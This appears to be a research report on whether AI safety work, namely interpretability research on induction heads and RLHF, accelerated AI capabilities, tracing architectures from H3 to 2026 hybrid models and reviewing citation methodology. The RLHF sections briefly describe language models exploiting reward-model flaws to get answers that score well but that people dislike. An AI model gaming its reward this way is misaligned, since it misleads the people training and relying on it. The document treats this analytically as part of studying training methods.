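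Citing and cited inventors disagreed, as expected. On similar questions about whether the citing inventor knew the earlier work, citing inventors gave an average answer of 2.5 out of 5, while cited inventors gave 3.2. Where both sides of a citation replied, the correlation between their answers was typically only about 0.25.

The placebos may have been too easy to tell apart from the cited patents. Inventors judged two-thirds of the placebos completely unrelated to their own invention, so part of the gap may reflect subject matter rather than influence. When Jaffe and colleagues adjusted for how related the inventors considered each patent, the estimated effect of a real citation fell by about 40 percent but remained clear.

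### Who adds the citations

Inventors may not know a patent that their own patent cites, because patent examiners, the officials who decide whether to grant a patent, also search for relevant earlier patents and add citations to them. *Patent citations as a measure of knowledge flows* (Alcácer and Gittelman, 2006) found that examiners add two-thirds of the citations on the average patent, and all of the citations on 40 percent of patents. *Applicant and Examiner Citations in US Patents* (Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat, 2008) put the average examiner share at 63 percent for US patents granted from 2001 to 2003. The share was especially high in electronics, communications and computing.

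The average share of citations that examiners add per patent can differ from their share of all citations. If examiners add all 3 citations on one patent and 9 of the 27 on another, their average share is 67 percent, but they have added only 12 of the 30 citations, or 40 percent. *Lens or Prism?* (Roach and Cohen, 2012) reports that examiners add just over 40 percent of all references to patents.

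Inventors do not supply all of the remaining citations either. In *Beyond the front page*, Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues (2025) surveyed US patent attorneys, who estimated that inventors supply only 20 to 29 percent of the patents on the list an applicant submits. The attorneys estimated that inventors supply 29 to 38 percent of the patents cited in the body of the text, where applicants describe how the invention works, and 54 to 57 percent of the scientific papers cited there.

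### Influence without a citation

The placebo survey could find citations that reflected no influence, but it was not designed to find uncited influence. Roach and Cohen looked for both. They matched the patents of 676 company research labs with a 1994 survey in which the labs' managers estimated how many of their projects used public research, mainly from universities and government labs. They call it an error of omission when a lab used knowledge without citing it, and an error of commission when a citation was made for a reason other than use.

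They found clear signs of omission. Labs reported using more public research, but did not cite more of it, if they valued consulting, contract research and joint projects with academics, spent more on basic research, or had used public research to finish an existing project. Labs where public research had suggested a new project did cite more scientific papers. There were also signs of commission, as labs that cited heavily in general cited more public research without reporting more use of it. Labs that relied on secrecy cited fewer scientific papers. In an illustrative model of how public research affects a lab's innovation, citations alone missed perhaps half of the effect.

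In published research, some ideas become so familiar that authors name them without citing their source. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, used machine learning to find these "hidden citations" across 343 topics in physics. The papers that introduced these topics received, on average, about one hidden citation for every explicit one. The more often papers discussed a topic, the less likely they were to cite its source (a correlation of −0.61). Meng and colleagues saw similar patterns in computer science, including for deep reinforcement learning.

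Hidden citations affect few papers, but those papers matter most to a trace. The source papers in physics averaged 434 explicit citations, compared with 1.4 for all physics papers in the collection. A safety technique with a widely used name, such as RLHF, is likely to have hidden citations. A trace can recover some of them, since around 60 percent of the hidden citations in physics came with a reference to another paper that did cite the source. Finding the others requires searching the full text for the technique's name.

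### Noise and bias

Whether these errors spoil a comparison depends on whether they are random. Suppose a random half of all citations reflect no influence. A research area with 1,000 citations from capability papers then has about 500 that do reflect influence, give or take 31. An area with 10,000 has about 5,000, give or take 98. The relative error falls from 6 percent to 2 percent, and would keep falling with more data. Jaffe and colleagues rely on this when they recommend patent citations for comparing flows of knowledge between regions or kinds of organisation, even though half of the individual citations reflect no influence.

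Collecting more citations does not reduce bias. Suppose one area has 1,000 citations, of which 30 percent reflect real influence, and another has 600, of which 60 percent do. The first area has more citations, but the second has had more influence, by 360 to 300. With ten times as many citations, ranking the areas by citation count would give the same wrong order with greater confidence.

In the lab survey, Roach and Cohen found that several citation measures had correlations of 0.51 to 0.87 with managers' reports when they compared whole industries, but only 0.14 to 0.23 when they compared individual labs. Averaging over an industry removes much of the noise, and industries differ widely in how much public research they use. Citations may therefore rank groups roughly correctly when the real differences are large, but small differences could easily come from citing habits.

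Several biases probably make citation counts understate the influence of safety papers. Counting every citation equally undervalues famous papers, omits hidden citations of well-known techniques and misses use by companies that publish nothing. Counts could also overstate influence if companies cite safety papers to look responsible. The size of these errors will vary by research area. For example, secrecy will hide more of the influence of an area whose techniques are mostly used in commercial training than of one that mainly serves academics.

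### What carries over to machine learning

Machine learning papers have no examiners, and their authors choose most of their own references, so the two-thirds figure has no counterpart in a trace of safety papers. The finding that half of patent citations matched no perceived communication shouldn't be applied to safety papers either, because examiners and attorneys caused much of that mismatch. The finding is similar to the 54 percent in the survey of scientists, but neither confirms the other because they measure different things.

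The nearest equivalent to an examiner is a peer reviewer who asks for more references. According to Teplitskiy and colleagues' *Status drives how we cite* (2020), an earlier report on the survey of scientists, authors had found 58 percent of the works they cited before the project began or in its early stages. They rated the influence of references found while drafting the paper about one point lower, on a five-point scale, than that of references they knew before the project. They gave their lowest quality ratings to references found during peer review. The date of discovery is thus a useful clue to influence in any field, but citation indexes don't record it.

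Where preprints are common, the wording of a citation may not show whether the cited work had any influence. A team may find a preprint of similar work a week before submitting its own paper and cite it as if it had shaped the project. Another team could use the same wording to cite that preprint after reading it a year earlier and changing its plans because of it.

The average citation in a long reference list also reflects less influence. Among the patents, inventors reported less spillover from each cited patent when their own patent cited many. If a machine learning paper has three essential references, they make up 10 percent of a list of 30 but about 3 percent of a list of 90. The share of influential citations measured in older papers with shorter lists would then be too high for newer papers with longer ones.

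The patent research is most relevant to unpublished company work. In the 1994 survey, nearly a quarter of the labs that reported using public research had no patents, and so had no citations to trace. Labs without patents reported using public research about as much as labs with them. The lack of a record did not show that a lab had ignored outside work, and it would be unsafe to infer that an AI company ignores outside work because it has stopped publishing.

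### A placebo test for safety papers

The placebo design could show how often capability researchers use the safety papers they cite. A version for machine learning might run as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of capability papers that cite at least one safety paper, including papers with citations that a classifier has labelled as background.
2. For each one, select a safety paper and an ordinary machine learning paper that it cites.
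3. Find a placebo for each of these two: an uncited paper of the same kind, with a similar topic, date and number of citations.
4. Ask an author of the capability paper about all four in random order. The questions should cover when the author learned of the paper, what the team took from it, whether that helped to build the system or only to test it, and what would have been different without it.
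5. Compare the cited papers with their placebos, then compare the result for safety papers with the result for ordinary papers.

The ordinary papers serve as a control group and make it harder for respondents to guess the survey's purpose. The questionnaire should call all four papers "related" rather than "cited", since respondents can check their own reference lists in seconds. Each control paper has to match the cited paper's topic closely. If the cited paper studies how language models copy text, a control paper about robot safety would make almost any citation look influential.

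A placebo may also have influenced the authors without being credited. To measure false reports separately, some questionnaires could include a paper that first appeared after the capability paper was online, listed without its date. An author who reports being influenced by that later paper is almost certainly mistaken.

Suppose that 30 percent of authors say a cited safety paper changed their method, and 6 percent say so of the placebo. The earlier correction for a classifier's errors works here too, with the placebo share as the false positive rate. If everyone who was influenced says so, the sensitivity is 1 and the true share is

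p = (0.30 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06) ≈ 0.26

With 200 replies, the 95 percent interval for the gap between 30 and 6 percent runs from about 17 to 31 percentage points, if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Getting that many replies would require contacting about 1,300 authors at the 15 percent response rate of the survey of scientists, or 540 at the rate for inventors. Two hundred replies are enough to show that safety papers had some influence, but comparing research areas takes more. If the gap were 24 points in one area and 14 in another, a survey with 200 replies from each would fail to detect the difference almost half the time.

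The answers could also improve the estimates of u, the probability of use, for citations outside the survey. If authors confirm 70 percent of the citations labelled as uses and 10 percent of those labelled as background, the same formula gives a u of 0.68 for the first group and 0.04 for the second. A trace could then apply those values to thousands of unsurveyed citations, provided the authors who replied resemble those who did not.

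## Did interpretability research lead to new language model architectures?

The best-documented path from a safety paper into capability research starts with a finding about how language models copy text. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published it in 2022 in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a study of the inner workings of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The paper counts as safety research under any rule that includes interpretability, as Silva and Oduro's does. Later that year, a team looking for an alternative to transformers that needed less computation used the finding to design a new kind of layer, H3. Layers influenced by H3 now make up three quarters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights in December 2026. It is hard to say how much interpretability contributed to these layers, because other lines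 of research also lead to them.

### Induction heads

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, components called attention heads let the model use earlier tokens for this prediction. An induction head is an attention head that continues a sequence the text has already contained. If a story introduces a character called Vera Holm and the token "Vera" later comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Holm", even if that name never occurred in the training data. The mechanism takes two steps, in two successive layers:

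1. While the model processes "Holm", a head in the earlier layer adds a record of the preceding token, so that this position now carries the information "Holm, after Vera".
2. When "Vera" reappears, the induction head in the later layer searches for a position with the record "after Vera", finds "Holm" and copies it into the prediction.

Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. Olsson and colleagues argued that they account for most of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training. If so, an architecture that can't copy in this way will probably make a poor language model, even if it needs little compute to run. Architecture researchers could therefore test a design quickly by training a tiny model on a copying puzzle and seeing whether it learns.

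### Why attention is costly on long texts

An attention layer compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and one of a million tokens needs about 500 billion. Sebastian Raschka, who documents the architectures of open models, explains that memory use also grows with the text, because each attention layer keeps an entry for every earlier token while the model writes.

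A recurrent layer avoids both costs by reading one token at a time and keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state. State space models are recurrent layers with a simple linear update:

new state = A × old state + B × token

output = C × new state + D × token

In the versions available in 2022, the matrices A, B, C and D were the same for every token. This made training fast, because a computer could process the whole text at once. But the models predicted text worse than transformers did.

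### What H3 took from induction heads

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason by testing small two-layer models on two tasks. In the induction task, the model sees a random sequence that ends with a repeated marker, such as "a b c # d e f g #", and has to give the token that followed the marker the first time, here "d". In associative recall, the model sees a sequence of pairs, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", and has to complete the last pair, here with "2". Fu and colleagues justified the choice of tasks by citing Olsson and colleagues' claim about in-context learning.

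| Two-layer model | Induction task (%) | Associative recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded from the failures of the two older models that state space models could not store the token that comes after a particular event or compare tokens at different places in the text. H3 adds a component for each task.

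The first is a shift. One part of the layer has a fixed matrix A that moves everything in the state down one place, so that [a, b, c] becomes [0, a, b]. The state then holds the last few tokens in order, and the layer can use the previous token together with the current one. The second component is multiplication. The layer computes three signals from each token, Q, K and V, and combines them as

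output = Q × memory(shift(K) × V)

where "memory" is a second state space model that can hold information for the rest of the text. A simplified example shows the part of the layer that handles the key "a", on the text "a 2 c 4 a":

| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the previous token "a"? (shifted K) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the token (V) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
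| Product, which goes into memory | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Content of memory | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Is the current token "a"? (Q) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first multiplication lets only the 2 into memory, and the second releases it only when "a" appears again. These steps match those of an induction head, because the shift links a token to its predecessor and the last multiplication retrieves that token when the predecessor appears again.

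Of the citations discussed here, H3's is the clearest example of use. The interpretability paper motivated a test, the test exposed a fault, and H3 was designed to fix that fault. The borrowed idea was therefore used to build the system, not only to examine it afterwards.

The gain on real text is less clear. Fu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, a transformer with 125 million parameters scored 20.6, H3 alone scored 21.0, and Gated State Spaces scored 24.0. A hybrid with two attention layers and H3 in the rest scored 19.6, 1.0 better than the transformer. But a hybrid of two attention layers and Gated State Spaces, which had nearly failed the induction task, scored 19.8. Adding two attention layers to each model therefore shrank H3's advantage over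 Gated State Spaces from 3.0 points to 0.2. This means most of the H3 hybrid's lead over the transformer didn't depend on what the researchers had learned from the induction task. The paper's other contribution, a faster way of computing state space models on graphics chips, didn't depend on it either.

### Hyena and Mamba

Michael Poli and colleagues' Hyena followed in 2023. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) describes it as the H3 architecture with the main state space model replaced by a long convolution, a weighted sum over earlier tokens. Hyena's acknowledgements state that the work "would not have been possible without", among other things, research on how transformers work inside, and name Olsson and colleagues' paper and two others. This is the strongest claim in the chain that an architecture depended on interpretability research, but it is also the weakest evidence, because people write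 acknowledgements to be generous and this one doesn't specify what the team took from the three papers. It is best treated as a courtesy, not as evidence of a direct link to induction heads. Hyena did use the induction heads research through H3, since it kept most of H3's structure.

The influence of interpretability research on Mamba is easier to trace. Gu and Dao argued that earlier state space models failed on language because they processed every token the same way and so could not store information selectively. Mamba makes the parameters B and C, and the size of each update, depend on the current token. Two tasks motivated this change. One was selective copying, in which the model has to reproduce certain tokens scattered among irrelevant ones. The other was the induction task, for which Gu and Dao cite Olsson and colleagues. Gu and Dao also used the induction task as a test, and Mamba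 solved it on sequences of more than a million tokens. On ordinary text, a 3-billion-parameter Mamba model matched transformers twice its size, and Mamba generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

Mamba also used the induction heads paper it cites, but less than H3 did, because the selective copying task exposes the same fault and adapts an older puzzle with no connection to interpretability. Mamba took more from H3 itself, merging H3's block with a standard part of the transformer. Tri Dao co-authored both the H3 and Mamba papers, so Mamba's use of H3 does not show that an independent team found H3 valuable.

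### From Mamba-2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The next layers in the chain store information in a matrix S, which works like a table of pairs. Each token writes a value v under a key k, and a later token can retrieve the value by presenting a similar key. The layers differ in how they make room for new pairs:

| Layer | Update of the memory | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention (2020) | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | Adds every pair and removes nothing |
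| DeltaNet (2021) | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − βₜ(Sₜ₋₁kₜ − vₜ)kₜᵀ | Replaces the value stored under the same key |
| Mamba-2 (2024) | Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | Fades the whole memory, then adds the pair |
| Gated DeltaNet (2024) | DeltaNet's update, applied to αₜSₜ₋₁ | Fades the memory, then replaces |
| Kimi Delta Attention (2025) | The same, with a separate α for each channel | Fades some parts of the memory faster than others |

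Dao and Gu also wrote the Mamba-2 paper, which *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) lists among the many papers that use associative recall. Mamba-2's visible link to the induction work is therefore the use of associative recall as a test, plus whatever Mamba-2 inherited from Mamba.

DeltaNet comes from a different family. Its update, the delta rule, dates from 1960, and Imanol Schlag and colleagues applied it to linear attention in 2021, a year before the induction heads paper. Few people used the result because the training method had to process tokens one at a time. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training algorithm that processes many tokens at once.

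The 2024 version of DeltaNet also borrowed from H3. Before the memory update, it mixes each token with its immediate neighbours in a short convolution, which Yang and colleagues describe as a generalisation of H3's shift. This is only a similarity, since other recurrent models had already made short convolutions common. The borrowing is direct in one hybrid model, where they explicitly followed H3 in keeping just two attention layers, one near the start and one in the middle.

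They also tested DeltaNet with and without the short convolution. In models with 340 million parameters, the convolution lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 29.1 to 28.2 and raised accuracy on a task of extracting facts from documents from 4.5 to 12.8 percent. It made perplexity slightly worse in GLA, a related architecture. The two attention layers mattered more for recall. In larger models, they raised accuracy on a task of extracting facts from web pages from 49.5 to 71.0 percent.

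*Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) joined the two families in a model called Gated DeltaNet, which combines Mamba-2's fading with the delta rule and keeps the short convolution. Of its two parents, Mamba-2 and DeltaNet, only Mamba-2 descends from H3. Average accuracy on common-sense tests was 52.1 percent for DeltaNet, 54.9 for Mamba-2 and 55.3 for Gated DeltaNet, so the fading contributed more than the delta rule on these tests. The delta rule made a large difference on a test that hides a number in about 4,000 tokens of text, where Gated DeltaNet scored 92 percent and Mamba-2 scored 56.

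*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi et al., 2026) describes Kimi Delta Attention as a variant of Gated DeltaNet with a finer gate. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the Chinese company Moonshot used Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of the 93 layers of Kimi K3, whose weights it released in July 2026, and kept all 69 in K3.1 Pro that November. The other 24 are attention layers. In K3 they attend to the entire preceding text, while in K3.1 Pro each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier positions that the model selects.

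Companies other than Moonshot also use hybrid designs. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has Gated DeltaNet in 36 of its 48 layers, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine Mamba-2 with a few attention layers. Upstage's Solar Open 2 uses Kimi Delta Attention in three of every four attention layers, according to Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports a median full-attention share of a quarter among seven hybrids from that year.

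### Which of H3's ideas survived

H3's perfect score came from an easy version of the puzzle, with at most 20 different tokens. Arora and colleagues used 8,192 different tokens and put 32 pairs in each text. At the largest model size, attention gave the correct answer a probability of 100 percent, Mamba 90 percent and DeltaNet 85 percent. Hyena reached 30 percent, and H3, which researchers had designed around recall, reached only 1 percent.

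To find out why Mamba succeeded, Arora and colleagues used interchange interventions, a method from interpretability. They corrupted the key in a text, for example by changing the "A" in "A 2 C 3 … A", so that the model could no longer answer correctly. Then they ran the model on the corrupted text, but replaced its internal values at a single position with those from the intact text. If this restored the right answer, the model had been relying on information at that position.

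When Arora and colleagues restored the activations at the position of the value, "2", transformers again gave the correct answer, as expected of an induction head. Mamba at first seemed to store nothing there. Examining its components showed that the short convolution carried the key forward, usually to the token just after the value, from which the state space part could retrieve the pair. Mamba failed the task when they removed the convolution or narrowed it to a single token, but learned it when the convolution was two tokens wide.

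H3's shift was meant to combine each token with the one before it, and a convolution two tokens wide does the same. The shift therefore survives in a more general form, and in Mamba, whether recall works at all can depend on it. hfviewer (2026), a website that traces the structure of published models, lists short convolutions among the parts of Kimi Delta Attention too. The multiplications also remain, since a query still selects what the layer reads from memory. Keeping a few attention layers has become standard.

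H3's memory, which worked by the same fixed rule for every token, disappeared. In Mamba and DeltaNet, how the memory changes depends on the current token, which is probably why they pass the harder test and H3 fails. The experiment doesn't isolate that difference, but it shows that the shift isn't enough, because Hyena also has a short convolution and does badly.

The shift isn't always necessary either. On a second puzzle, in which related tokens need not be neighbours, Mamba learned without the convolution and reached 93 percent at the largest size. Yang and colleagues found that DeltaNet solved the hardest setting of another recall task with no convolution. Today's models could therefore probably replace the shift, though it helps them and is the most traceable piece of H3 they contain.

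### Would these layers have come anyway?

Nearly every idea in the chain has a source outside interpretability. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall back to neural network research from 2014. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that H3's multiplications came from linear attention, and Gu and Dao call H3's shift a standard local convolution. Mamba's selection is a form of gating, which recurrent network researchers had used for decades. A state space model from 2020 had already let the size of its updates vary over time.

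DeltaNet is the best evidence that another team would have found the same fault. In 2021, Schlag and colleagues pointed out that linear attention can hold only a limited number of distinct keys, beyond which stored pairs interfere with each other and exact recall fails. They proposed the delta rule to fix this and tested it on synthetic retrieval tasks. Their diagnosis is close to the one Fu and colleagues reached from the induction task, and it appeared before the induction heads paper. Slow training then held DeltaNet back for three years, and a better understanding of transformers would not have fixed that.

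Interpretability research may still have contributed. The old state space models scored 78 and 86 percent on associative recall, which a team might have blamed on poor tuning, but their scores of 6.8 and 35.6 percent on the induction task were much harder to overlook. The claim that induction explains most of in-context learning also gave researchers a reason to build an architecture around a toy problem. H3 and Mamba set the standard that DeltaNet had to beat in 2024, so they may have helped to revive interest in it.

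The induction heads paper probably made H3 arrive some months earlier and had a much smaller effect on Kimi Delta Attention. In the sum for E, u is close to 1 for H3 because its developers explained what they used. For Kimi Delta Attention, the use is indirect and d is low because the delta rule, gating and short convolutions were all available elsewhere.

The gain, g, is uncertain too. These layers greatly reduce the computation needed to process long texts, but published comparisons rarely isolate their effect. According to hfviewer, Moonshot credits K3 with about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, but that figure reflects several changes combined. Raschka warns that nobody can attribute such a difference to the mix of layers alone without matched tests.

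### The debate over publishing interpretability research

H3 started an argument in 2023 on the online forums where AI safety researchers discuss their work. Until then, the worry that interpretability might speed up AI had been mostly theoretical. The person who drew attention to the paper thought that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, because such architectures were unlikely to become the state of the art. Another participant agreed that H3 should change few minds, writing that ideas from interpretability had inspired new designs before but none of the gains had lasted as models grew. Hand-designed structure in neural networks rarely lasts, with a few exceptions such as attention.

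Others thought publishing was risky even if H3 had no lasting effect. They argued that far more people work on capabilities than on safety, and that capability problems are easier, so a general insight into neural networks is likely to help capabilities first. Some of them wanted researchers to share sensitive results only within trusted groups. One suggested studying what models value instead of how they work in general, expecting those findings to be less useful to engineers who want a stronger model. Another argument was that interpretability had produced few capability gains only because it was still too weak to contribute much to anything, including safety.

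Defenders of open publication replied that secrecy would deprive interpretability, a tiny field, of the recruits and criticism it needed. Tools improve when thousands of people use and repair them. One person would have accepted capabilities being six months further ahead after five years if it meant everyone could easily look inside their models.

By 2026, hybrids of recurrent and attention layers had reached the top tier of language models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, at its release, came second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work by AI agents. Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026. It is not public whether those closed models use similar layers. Soon after Mamba appeared, one participant in this argument wrote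 that the earlier case for dismissing such designs looked substantially weaker. Anyone who dismisses interpretability's effect on capabilities can no longer argue that the designs don't scale, and has to argue instead that interpretability research made little difference.

That argument is fairly good in this case. If Anthropic had shared the induction heads paper only with trusted groups, architecture teams would still have had associative recall, linear attention and the delta rule, so today's hybrids would probably have arrived only slightly later. The harm to interpretability research would have been larger, because the paper gave later researchers a mechanism to look for, and Arora and colleagues needed it to explain how Mamba works.

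Their own study may be harder to defend on the same grounds. It recommends using interpretability methods to design architectures, and it shows which component of Mamba performs a particular job and what happens without it, which an engineer can use directly. If such an experiment leads to a new layer, older puzzles and the delta rule will not be enough to argue that the layer would have appeared anyway.

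## How much did research on human feedback speed up AI development?

It is easy to show that AI companies adopted RLHF. OpenAI published the method and used it to train ChatGPT, and other developers soon did the same. In the sum for E, u is therefore close to 1 for many of the best-known systems of recent years. People disagree about the other two factors, which are how much RLHF improved those systems and how much later the improvement would have come without the safety researchers who worked on it.

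### How RLHF works

A language model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF trains the model further on people's judgements of its answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into a series of models called InstructGPT:

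1. People write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
2. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from rankings on 33,000 prompts to predict which answer people will prefer.
3. The language model answers another 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

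The reward model gives each answer a score r. Its estimate of how likely a person is to prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent probability of being chosen, while an answer that scores 2 has a 73 percent probability of being chosen over one that scores 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. People only have to say which answer is better, which is easier than rating each one.

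The third step then maximises

r(answer) − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the supervised model)

The second term penalises the language model for drifting from what it learned in the first step. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.46 points. The reward model only approximates people's taste, so without the penalty the language model tends to find answers that score well but that people dislike.

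### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

In the best-known early paper on RLHF, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots, not to use language. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. With between 30 minutes and five hours of this feedback, the programs learned most of the tasks without seeing the real score. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is hard to write a scoring formula.

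Christiano and colleagues built on an existing idea. They cite a long line of earlier work and note that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. They describe their contribution as scaling the approach up to modern neural networks and much harder tasks.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is not clearly a safety paper. It mentions concerns that AI systems might pursue goals that differ from human values, but its aims also include learning tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate, and using little feedback, which would suit a capability paper equally well. The InstructGPT paper is easier to label because it came from OpenAI's alignment team and describes its work as alignment research. A strict labelling rule could therefore exclude the first paper in the chain and include the last, which would change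 how much credit safety research gets for the work in between.

Extending research on human feedback to language models took several years. Paul Christiano recalls in his 2023 forum post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that a first attempt in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger team began work in 2018 and finished its first project in 2019.

The following year, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using nearly 65,000 human comparisons. The paper measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the post author's own. A model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61 percent of the time after training on feedback, while a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries won 43 percent. Length accounts for some of the advantage, because models trained on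 feedback wrote longer summaries. In a larger pair of models, length explained about a third of the gap.

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. The survey *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023) describes ChatGPT as a version of a newer model, GPT-3.5, trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

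### Preference, usefulness and ability

The most famous result about RLHF is that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that when the two models were the same size, at 175 billion parameters, people chose InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. The extra training took 1.6 percent as much computation as training GPT-3. People who had not helped produce the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

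Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, translate such results into computing power. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times more training computation a model would need to match a technique's improvement through ordinary training alone. For InstructGPT they estimate a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on some standard language benchmarks, and none on many others. They have little confidence in any single estimate, and warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the computation. The InstructGPT figures also cover the whole procedure, including the supervised step, so they overstate what RLHF added.

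InstructGPT was more useful than GPT-3 in ways that customers would notice. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But RLHF also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax, and recovered most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the third step. They wanted the tax to be low because developers might not adopt a safety technique that makes models worse, so making the technique commercially attractive was part of the safety plan.

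Exam scores give a different picture again. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on multiple-choice questions:

| Exam | Before RLHF (%) | After RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7 | 63.3 |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5 | 67.5 |
| LSAT | 67.0 | 72.0 |
| SAT, mathematics | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| AP art history | 72.5 | 66.2 |
| SAT, writing | 90.9 | 84.1 |
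| Average of all exams | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The large changes on single exams mean less than they seem to. The gain on the 60-question chemistry exam, for example, is seven more right answers. On average RLHF made almost no difference, and the report concludes that it did not substantially alter the model's underlying capability. OpenAI left written answers out of the test because the way it collected them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The test therefore measures GPT-4's knowledge and reasoning, and excludes most of what RLHF is meant to improve.

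The change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 shows the opposite pattern. According to *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI*, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 in the top tenth, yet people preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's only 70 percent of the time. This figure is not strictly comparable with the 85 percent in the InstructGPT study, which used different prompts. Still, RLHF changed people's preferences more than this large increase in ability did, even though it did not change exam scores.

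How much RLHF advanced capabilities depends on what counts as capability. It had almost no effect on models' exam scores, but for how well they did what someone asked, it was worth more than a hundredfold increase in model size. Doing what people ask matters more for a company's revenue, while exam performance probably matters more for how far the underlying technology has advanced. If RLHF sped up AI development, it did so mostly by making language models into products that attracted users and investment.

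### Feedback training in 2026

Developers still train models on people's preferences in 2026, but this is now one stage among several. They also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, which has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning. Mistakes in a reward model are easier to exploit than mistakes in a checker that runs a program, so training with a checker can continue for longer before the model learns to exploit the scoring. Preference training remains important for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, helpfulness and judgement about which requests to refuse. AI models now give some of the feedback that people used to give.

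The newer training shares some engineering with RLHF, since both apply reinforcement learning to a large language model already trained on text. Teams that had built systems for RLHF may have been able to start on it sooner. That would be a further contribution to capabilities, possibly larger than the effect of ChatGPT, but nobody seems to have estimated it. The 2023 debate took place before most of the work on the newer training.

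### Would supervised training have worked as well?

Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He argued that researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone had tried the basic solution. He wrote that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have hidden how capable language models already were, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later.

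Christiano's main critic in the comments replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had just become a worldwide success. Christiano disagreed. The underlying model had improved considerably between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, and reached a public that had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

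Comparing two earlier OpenAI models comes close to a direct test of RLHF's effect. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. Another participant had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. Text-davinci-003 may also have had different initial training, so any difference between the two models may not be due to RLHF alone.

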